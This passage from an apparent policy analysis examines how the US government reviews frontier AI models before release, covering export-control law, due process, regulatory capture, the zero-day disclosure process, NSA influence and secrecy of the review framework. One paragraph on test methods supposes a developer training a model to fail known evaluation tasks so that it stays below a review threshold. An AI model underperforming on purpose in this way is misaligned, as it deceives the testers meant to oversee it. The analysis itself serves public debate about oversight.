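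Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But the comparison is loose, because that ban covered help to groups the government had named, whereas a developer that releases a model to everyone isn't working with any such group.

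### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authority from Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine and found no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

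A developer challenging a licensing system based on an old statute would therefore be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone. If only those three justices accepted it, the developer would need two more votes based on the statute's plain wording. It might well get them, since "export" does not naturally describe a sale to customers within the United States.

The doctrine threatens a general licensing system more than a single letter. The three justices found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and Commerce had likewise never used export controls to restrict access to a model before June. But the tariffs had raised more than $200 billion from importers across the economy, whereas the June letter covered two products. Congress has also expressly authorized Commerce to license exports, so the government would have a better argument for controls that really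 were limited to foreigners.

### Would a licensing law survive?

Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about a new licensing law. Courts have repeatedly upheld rules aimed at what software does, preventing mass casualties is about as strong a public interest as a government can have, and a licensing procedure can include the safeguards courts want. They accept that Congress would have to pass the law first.

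Opponents could reply that a general-purpose model is a tool for producing speech, so a release ban affects millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. Safety tests could also change what a model will discuss, even if officials meant them to be neutral. And the harm from a model is usually only predicted, while *The Progressive* concerned the hydrogen bomb, which was known to work.

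Whether a power to stop releases would survive a court challenge depends heavily on how it is drafted. A statute limited to a few severe hazards, with public criteria, a short deadline and court review, would have a good chance, especially for hosted models. A ban on releasing weights would be harder to defend because it looks more like a ban on publication, although the danger from released weights is harder to reverse. A mandatory permit system that rested only on an executive order would probably fail before a judge considered the First Amendment.

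### Ralls and the wind farms

Even a valid power can be used unfairly. The leading case on the right to answer a security decision involved Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 it bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training, and notified CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and that September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Nobody showed Ralls the evidence behind either order.

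Ralls sued. The statute bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to prohibit a purchase, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could still review whether the procedure was fair. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government could not take them without due process. The company was entitled to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but the government could keep classified evidence secret. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls gave up the projects.

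Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June, because it owned the models and already had paying customers. Lutnick's letter did not give reasons that the company could rebut. The government could have cited old Supreme Court rulings in response, which held that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade. A developer waiting for permission to release a model would have a weaker claim than one whose model is already on sale. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

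### Appeals against export decisions

Export law offers less recourse than *Ralls* might suggest. Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company can appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, usually within 45 days, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Even if this appeal was open to Anthropic, Kessler, the under secretary, would have had to review a letter signed by his own boss.

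Courts can still hear claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute, but such claims are hard to prove. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington rejected a request by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, to suspend export restrictions that Commerce had imposed over alleged forced labour. The company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court saw no clear breach of the export statute. Anthropic would have faced the same obstacle. A judge might have considered whether access counts as an export, but probably not whether Amazon's jailbreak was too trivial to justify the order.

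The only known lawsuit against the directive came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who could no longer use Fable. It sued on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the directive, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

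Anthropic did go to court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In that case it could argue that the department had acted arbitrarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The export exemption would have kept Anthropic from making the same claim of arbitrariness against Lutnick's letter.

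Courts are also slow. Ralls waited almost 22 months after Obama's order for the appeal ruling, and a frontier model would be long out of date by then. Developers therefore need a quick appeal within the government as well as access to a court.

### What a contestable decision needs

A developer can contest a decision effectively only if the procedure gives it four things:

- **Notice.** A named official should identify the model version, the hazard, the legal power and the exact uses that must stop. Anthropic had to work out within hours whether "release" included ordinary use. Customers should also get notice, since they may lose a product their business depends on.
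- **Reasons.** The developer should receive the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, as in *Ralls*. For a jailbreak, this means enough detail to reproduce the fault, because otherwise the developer can neither dispute it nor fix it. Employees or lawyers with security clearance could examine the secret evidence.
- **A different reviewer.** The person who hears the appeal should not have made the first decision or work for the person who did. A small panel with technical staff from agencies outside the case could rule within ten days, followed by a court that can read classified evidence in private.
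- **A way out.** The order should specify what the developer must fix and who will retest the model. Lutnick's letter was to stay in force until Commerce replaced or withdrew it, with no test that Anthropic could pass to end it. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, so the order should also have an expiry date.

In an emergency, officials could issue the order first and hold the hearing within a few days. This would allow the speed Loveless defends, provided the hearing took place. In June, Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations.

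## Capture by industry, by politicians and by the reviewing agencies

Capture steers a reviewer away from its public purpose to serve other interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit, because a company has far more at stake in a ruling than any one member of the public. Later economists extended the idea to politicians and to regulators serving their own interests. When a developer and officials settle a case in private, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was based on the model's dangers.

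Capture changes the threshold in the earlier inequality. An honest agency holds a model when the chance of danger exceeds *H*/(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm from a false clearance and *H* the harm from a false hold. If the agency also gains *B* from holding, whether or not the model is dangerous, the threshold becomes (*H* − *B*)/(*C* + *H*). With *C* = 19 and *H* = 1, the honest threshold is 5 per cent. An official who hopes to work for the developer, and so loses one unit by holding (*B* = −1), would use a threshold of 10 per cent. An agency that gains 0.6 from a hold would use 2 per cent. For a politician, *B* may depend on who made the model, so two equally dangerous models could receive different decisions.

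### Industry: access, staff and test methods

CAISI depends on developers for the models it tests, and a developer that resented a finding could end its agreement. Since June, developers have also depended on CAISI, because one that left would risk a letter like Lutnick's. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the framework as relying on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

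The centre also relies on developers' staff. OpenAI, for example, kept experts in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests, according to Axios. This was sensible, since a model's makers know best how to get its full performance out of it. But they are also well placed to explain away a bad result, and a centre with a budget for a few dozen people may have nobody able to challenge them. Even without bribery, testers can come to see problems as the developer does if they spend their days with its engineers, use its definitions of risk and may want jobs there.

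None of this proves that industry has captured the centre. The government's harshest action of 2026 hurt one of the largest developers, which is hard to explain if developers control their reviewers. But the action followed a tip from Amazon's chief executive, so companies may be able to use a reviewer against one another.

*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that may identify with the industry, and a public hearing at which watchdog groups can challenge its proposals. The hearing's value depends on how effective the watchdogs are. In pre-deployment review of AI models, watchdogs have had nothing to challenge, because nobody publishes a proposal.

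Congress could reduce the centre's dependence on developers by requiring them to provide access, so that a developer couldn't respond to an unfavourable report by withdrawing it. Testers could choose their own tools and setups, and hear the developer's explanation only after recording their results. A waiting period before testers join a company they have tested would also help, but the centre already struggles to recruit, and too long a period would drive away the people it most needs. Private verifiers paid by developers would have a more direct form of the same conflict of interest.

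### Rules that only some companies have seen

The August framework gives some companies a more visible advantage. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarised Semafor's reporting that smaller and open-source developers were generally not invited to the briefings.

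In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They range from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and Demand Progress on the left. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that showing the rules only to the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The groups accept that some parts of the framework may have to stay secret.

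The complaint on behalf of open-source developers needs qualifying, because the framework exempts open models from review and expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release, sources told Axios. A small company that publishes its weights so avoids the delay and expense of a review. Meta and Nvidia, which have released open models, were at the August briefing, so size seems to have mattered more than openness.

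Small developers of closed models have the stronger case. The framework covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks, but sources said it doesn't clearly define either term. A start-up has to guess whether its model is covered, while a large developer can call an official and ask. Industry sources told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. A start-up might then launch without a review and learn later that officials had expected one.

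### The early-access list

Officials also influence which customers get a new model first. When Commerce partly lifted its ban on June 26, more than 100 companies and institutions were to get Mythos 5, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the Mythos 5 group as roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and reports that about 20 organisations were approved for GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not disclose the names or types of those 20. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its own list consisted of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

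De Mooy found no published criteria for the list of about 100, and calls it "industrial policy without accountability". A place on the list is valuable, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a strong hacking model six weeks early can repair its systems while a rival's stay exposed, and a security firm can build products that its competitors can't yet match.

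Having the government choose who gets early access could correct the commercial bias of the lists that developers used to draw up, since a rural hospital may need access more than a developer's best customer does. But it also gives every company that wants early access a reason to please the officials who grant it.

The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners, because thieves might use the names to locate the model. Useful criteria would include how many people depend on the organisation's systems, whether it can fix the flaws it finds and how well it can guard the model. Some places could go to the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, because one repair to that software protects thousands of organisations. Officials should give a reason to applicants they turn down.

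### Politicians: clearance as a lever

A developer loses revenue every week it waits for clearance, so officials have a fair chance of getting concessions that have nothing to do with the model's dangers. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government might first ask for safeguards against hacking and later ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where a 2022 requirement to register algorithms grew into a system in which regulators withheld approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values".

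The courts and the First Amendment would make the same path much harder to follow in the United States. But two American security reviews in 2025 ended with terms that went well beyond the usual security safeguards.

**US Steel.** Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. US Steel is based in Pittsburgh, and both parties badly wanted to win Pennsylvania in 2024. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both opposed the sale during the campaign. The members of CFIUS couldn't agree on the sale, and Biden prohibited it in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the sale in June, after the companies accepted a national security agreement.

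The agreement commits the companies to invest $11 billion by 2028 and gives the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers. The government paid nothing for it and gets no dividends. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, cut the promised investment or close certain plants. Trump holds these powers while in office, and after that they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

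The administration argues that the country needs steel for weapons and infrastructure, and that a foreign owner's promises mean little without a way to enforce them. This is a good argument for a veto over plant closures but a much weaker one for a veto over the company's name. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the 800 workers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it dropped the plan after Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to stop it. Supporters could say the agreement worked as intended, but the episode also shows that a one-time review can leave a president with lasting power over ordinary business decisions.

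In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in return for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down.

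Trump defended the arrangement by calling the H20 obsolete, Lutnick argued that selling China weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and Bessent presented the payments as a benefit to taxpayers. If the first two claims are right, they justify approving the sales, but they don't explain the payment, because giving the Treasury a share of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip safer. The export statute also bars fees for licence applications, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports.

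The payment gives the government a financial interest in clearance, which makes *B* negative. A 15 per cent share of $5 billion in sales would be $750 million. The H20 arrangement raised little because China discouraged its companies from buying the chip. When Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 that December, he asked for 25 per cent. In January 2026 the administration turned this into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which is probably easier to defend in court.

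The reported conditions for Fable 5's return concerned security, and there is no public sign that officials asked Anthropic or OpenAI for money, shares or political favours. Still, developers have reason to worry about politics. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that companies without clear rules are "navigating personalities and broader politics". It also says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been public about his disdain for Anthropic. Hegseth's department includes the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered.

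A law could limit clearance conditions to those that reduce a hazard the testers have recorded, and rule out payments, shares and demands about a model's political answers. Such a law might allow a counterpart of the veto over plant closures if officials could tie it to a specific danger, but it would not allow counterparts of the headquarters clause or the 15 per cent.

### CAISSI and the White House

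The testing centre's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The replacement, Chris Fall, left in July, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, broadly supports this account. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the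 centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The centre had stopped publishing its research. Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Both views are plausible, partly because the centre never had much independence. It already answered to Lutnick, a political appointee, and its tests reportedly had little influence on the June decision on Fable 5. Testing may do more good if the results go directly to Kratsios instead of stopping at a department.

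The informality is harder to defend, because without a written reporting line an official can ask for softer wording in a phone call. A written line would let a member of Congress find out who saw a result and who changed it. The White House could keep the benefits of closeness and remove much of the risk by letting the centre's technical staff enter their findings in a permanent record before any political appointee sees them. Officials could then disagree with a finding but not erase it. A fixed term for the director would not necessarily stop a president from firing them, but it would make the firing more conspicuous.

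### Agencies with something to gain: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A reviewing agency can also steer a decision towards its own interests without outside pressure. The best American example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, so that everyone gets a fix, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers.

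Keeping a software flaw secret can be dangerous. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before hackers stole the tool built on it and put it online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals or spies used the tool to spread WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

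The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010. ("Equities" is Washington's word for the interests that each agency has at stake.) The review board includes agencies that exploit flaws, such as the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, alongside Homeland Security, Energy, State, Commerce and others that mostly want them fixed. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

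1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work.
3. The agencies try to agree, and the finder can bring in experts to argue its side. If they can't agree, the board votes. A losing agency can appeal.
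4. If the board votes to disclose, the finder has seven business days to do so. If it votes to keep the flaw, it looks at the case again every year. It has one business day to reconsider if someone else starts exploiting the flaw.

The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

The process has two large exemptions. Agencies don't have to submit flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or flaws a foreign government shared under a similar understanding. They only have to report these to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. An agency could therefore avoid a vote by buying a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement.

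For the first three years, agencies didn't follow the process. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so alone even though the charter required it to involve the other agencies. The government revised the charter in 2017 to put more weight on the public interest. Andi Wilson, an analyst who welcomed the new openness, objected in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that "this is policy not law", so any administration could change it. Congress has since written only the reporting requirement into law.

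Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and previously the head of the NSA's main hacking unit, gave the White House's defence. In a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017), in *Document*, he called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He argued that criminals and hostile states would keep hoarding the flaws they found, and that American disclosures would probably not fix the same ones. He said he knew of no country that disclosed everything it found.

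The government has said that it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through the process. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the only public count, 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new cases and 10 were flaws that the board had kept in earlier years. If the 90 per cent applied to the new cases, the board kept only about three. But the office did not publish the number kept, and a simple percentage gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a flaw in every major operating system, the kind that spy agencies presumably fight hardest to keep.

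The office also doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws were fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public can't see how often agencies that exploit flaws outvote agencies that defend against them. Without a public record of those votes, outsiders can't tell whether a mixed board restrains the agencies with something to gain or only adds other agencies' approval to what they already wanted.

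### The NSA's power over covered models

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA more control over the threshold for covered models than it has over its own zero-days, because other agencies can only advise the NSA's director and can't outvote the agency.

A model that is good at hacking finds many zero-days. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, and that Anthropic reports Mythos found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By comparison, the board disclosed 39 flaws in a year. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will find so many flaws.

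The NSA could gain from a covered designation in several ways. It would get up to 30 days with the model before the partners do. While few others have the model, flaws the model could find in foreign systems stay unpatched. If the agency helps choose the partners, it also influences which software gets repaired first. A low threshold for designation would cover more models and so increase these benefits.

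But a sudden public release could also help attackers break into the government networks that the NSA protects. An agency concerned only with defense might want the same low threshold and delay, so the decision alone would not reveal the motive. Under the order, a designation also gives the NSA only 30 days and no power to block a release. These are reasons to remove the temptation but keep the NSA involved, because no other agency knows as much about skilled attacks.

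The Federal Register text makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and non-disclosure. It doesn't specify whether the NSA may use a developer's model to find flaws for its own operations, and the framework that might settle this is secret. A non-disclosure agreement with the developer would presumably protect the developer's secrets but not a flaw that the model found in somebody else's software. An agency might still try to claim the old exemption for both.

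The framework could close these gaps by banning the use of submitted models for spying or attacks during the review, and by requiring disclosure of every flaw found in that period unless the full board voted to keep it secret. The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, which handles defence, could run the tests without giving the agency's hackers access. The threshold could also be subject to CISA's agreement, since CISA has no foreign spying mission and gains nothing from leaving flaws unfixed.

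### Are several reviewers harder to capture than one?

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give the main theoretical argument for dividing a review. They assume that regulators might accept a bribe to hide what they know about a company. Splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators reduces each one's discretion, which makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

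Suppose, for example, that two agencies each examine one hazard. The first agency's silence is worth $10 million to the developer if the second agency is going to clear the model, but only $2 million if the second is going to object. A single regulator in charge of both hazards would know which case applied and could demand up to $10 million. A regulator who sees only one hazard doesn't know, so the most it can demand and be certain the developer will accept is $2 million. The government can then keep that regulator honest with a reward of just over $2 million. The bribe could also be a job or future cooperation instead of cash.

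The result depends on that certainty. Laffont and Martimort find that it holds as long as regulators make only offers that the company would accept whatever its characteristics. The result also depends on the agencies not telling each other what they have found, which is another reason for each to record its own assessment before they share evidence.

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that a company keeps less profit from its private information under two regulators than under one, but that the outcome is also less efficient. For AI models, that inefficiency could mean slower releases or more conditions than the danger warrants.

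The opposing argument is that every veto gives someone another place to apply pressure. Whether this matters depends on what that person wants. Suppose each of five agencies independently has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, and an uncaptured agency always judges correctly.

| Rule | Chance that capture clears a dangerous model | Chance that capture holds a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency decides** | 10% | 10% |
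| **Any one objection blocks** | 0.001% | 41% |
| **Two objections block** | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| **Three objections, a majority, block** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **Each agency has a veto in its own field only** | 10% | 41% |

If each of the five agencies had a veto, a developer would have to capture all of them to get a dangerous model cleared, but a rival could hold up a safe model by capturing just one. Vetoes therefore protect strongly against developers seeking clearance, but they also make delay easy for anyone who wants it, including an agency with its own reasons.

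Field vetoes do worst in the table. If only the Department of Energy can recognise a nuclear danger, a developer has to win over only that department, while someone who wants to hold a safe model can try to win over any of the five agencies. Field vetoes are still worth having, because under majority vote, agencies that know nothing about nuclear weapons would usually clear the dangerous model even without capture. But each field needs a second opinion, for example from a weapons laboratory that didn't take part in the first test, and written reasons that other experts can check.

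The figures in the table also depend on the agencies being captured independently, which is least realistic when the pressure is political. The president appoints the heads of all five agencies and can usually fire them. If the president wants a favoured developer's model cleared, five vetoes may offer little more protection than one. Protection against a president has to come from outside the executive branch, through courts, Congress and limits written into law.

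Dividing the decision can also hide who is to blame, as it did for GPT-5.6, whose clearance nobody publicly signed. If several agencies clear a model that later helps someone shut down a hospital, or hold a harmless one for three months, each can blame the others. Officials who expect to escape blame have less reason to resist pressure. Recording each agency's vote and having one named official sign the result would restore some of their reason to resist, even if the votes stayed secret for a year or two.

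## Secrecy and public reporting

Recorded votes do little to deter outside pressure unless someone outside the agencies eventually reads them. In 2026 the public could read very little about American model reviews.

### Five things that can be secret

A government can hide the rules of a review, the fact that a review is under way, the test methods, the findings, and the reasons for a decision. A good reason for hiding one of these often doesn't justify hiding the others.

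The rules cover which models enter the review, how long it takes and who decides. Publishing them could help a developer stay just below a threshold and would show foreign governments which abilities worry Washington most, though they could probably guess. Secrecy has larger drawbacks, because developers, their customers and allied governments can't plan around rules they haven't read. Conner notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which presumably matters to Britain's testers. According to CyberScoop, five Democratic senators argued in August that companies may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly cut off American ones.

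There is a better case for hiding a review's existence while it is under way. If the review were announced, rivals would learn the launch schedule and thieves would learn that there is a new model worth stealing. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential for similar reasons. But this argument mostly stops applying once the model is released, because customers then have an interest in knowing whether anyone tested it.

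The case for secrecy is strongest for test methods. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, a model can solve 40 per cent of them, and the threshold for review is 35 per cent. A developer that knew 50 of the tasks could train the model to fail them. If those tasks were typical, the score would fall to 0.4 × 150/200 = 30 per cent, and the model would avoid review even though its abilities had not changed. Secrecy also protects the NSA's hacking methods. However, a bad test can stay in use for years if no outsider sees it. The agencies could publish the test's design and some retired tasks, and keep the tasks still in use secret.

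Published findings could help attackers. Anyone who reads about a jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes it, and criminals can use a ranking of models by hacking ability to decide which one to try first. Security researchers give software makers time to fix a flaw, commonly about 90 days, before publishing it. The same delay works for jailbreaks of hosted models but not for those of downloaded models, whose weights nobody can repair remotely.

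Biologists faced the same problem in December 2011, when a federal advisory board asked two journals to publish the results of studies on making bird flu spread between ferrets but omit the methods. The board changed its position after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Results for AI models are often already public because developers publish scores themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. A government summary that a model "can find serious flaws in common software" would give an attacker little extra help, but the prompts and working attack code would help a lot.

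Publishing the reasons for a decision can expose a source, such as an informant who says that a foreign group is trying to buy access to a model. Officials may also argue less frankly if they expect their words to be published. But if no reasons are published, the public can't tell whether a decision was made for security or as a favour. The public needs to know at least what hazard the decision addressed, what legal power it relied on and which official made it. A developer may need evidence that would be unsafe to publish, so what it is entitled to see is a separate question.

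### The unpublished framework in court

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the White House finished its framework in August, the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. On September 1 it sued Commerce, Treasury and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that the complaint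 described a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The first response, from the science adviser's office, came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages were redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved.

In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. This is apparently the clearinghouse the June order assigned to Treasury. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement with the government, which then declined to produce the key documents. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office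 withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index the government had to supply.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework, dated July 31** | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal or presidential deliberation |
| **Draft executive order, dated May 24** | 7 | Internal or presidential deliberation; legal advice |
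| **28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners** | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government has a reasonable argument for withholding the messages, because they name organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool, and officials took those names from developers' confidential customer lists.

The argument for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it is poorly suited to withholding rules that officials wrote. When the government claims that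 a document is deliberative, courts give less protection to an adopted policy than to a draft. In 2013 a federal judge rejected a claim that a presidential directive on foreign aid was a privileged presidential communication and ordered its release. The directive was unclassified, and officials had circulated it widely. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the AI records by early November.

The index describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared" for access before release, and the earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework existed. This suggests that officials cleared the organisations that got models first, even if, as the White House said in July, GPT-5.6 needed no permission for its general release. The only record the government offered on its legal authority was the draft executive order.

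### The end of public test reports

The government's testers used to disclose more. In late 2024, under their original name, they published two reports with their British counterparts on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reports described the tests and results for hacking, biology and software development. Neither report is known to have helped an attacker.

Transformer reported that in May 2026 Commerce removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The framework was finished by August, but in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped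 publishing its research.

Despite the halt, the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and its draft guidance on measuring uplift are public. But Representative Ro Khanna objected that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). The centre also seems to have published no new reports on unreleased American models, which a buyer in Ohio would most want to read.

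The centre's staff also lost a written rule they could have cited if their data were suppressed, delayed or altered. On August 19 Commerce removed this protection from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The dispute behind the change concerned census reports, but the policy covers the whole department, including NIST.

Members of Congress from both parties have questioned the administration. In a June letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the reported halt and urged that the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked how officials judge a model's risk. Khanna (2026) gave Commerce until September 1 to justify blocking the reports and removing the documents on testing agreements. In October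 two Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

No substantive public answer has followed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in October that Commerce had not produced "a single responsive document" for any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). Those requests covered many subjects besides AI. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could request documents but not subpoena them.

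### Regulations: a public log with a gap

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important draft regulations before departments issue them. In the 1980s critics accused it of giving companies a private way to weaken rules. President Clinton responded in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires both OIRA and the departments to disclose information about the review.

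Suppose the EPA sends OIRA a draft limit on a chemical, and a manufacturer asks OIRA for a meeting. OIRA must invite the EPA and record in a public log who attended, when, and what they discussed. After the EPA issues the rule, it must identify the substantive changes made during the review and say which ones OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the drafts the two agencies exchanged.

GAO found that agencies followed these requirements only partly. In 1998 it reported that four agencies had complete public documentation for about a quarter of the 122 rules it examined. Its 2009 audit was more favourable. Of 12 rules that it followed through OIRA review, 10 had changed, and the records generally met the order's requirements. But agencies still disagreed about which changes were "substantive" and did not consistently attribute them to OIRA. By then, the budget office had carried out one of GAO's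 eight earlier recommendations on openness.

A larger gap in disclosure comes before the official review begins. The budget office held that the disclosure rules did not cover informal discussions of a draft before the agency submitted it. GAO pointed out in 2003 that OIRA itself thought it could have its greatest influence at that stage.

The log has still been useful. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, used it in 2011 to count 1,080 meetings over about a decade. Roughly 65 per cent of the outside participants represented industry and 12 per cent public interest groups. The count gave OIRA's critics and defenders the same figures to argue about, though it doesn't prove that industry got what it wanted. There is no such count for meetings between AI developers and the White House.

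### Pathogens: three cases and no names

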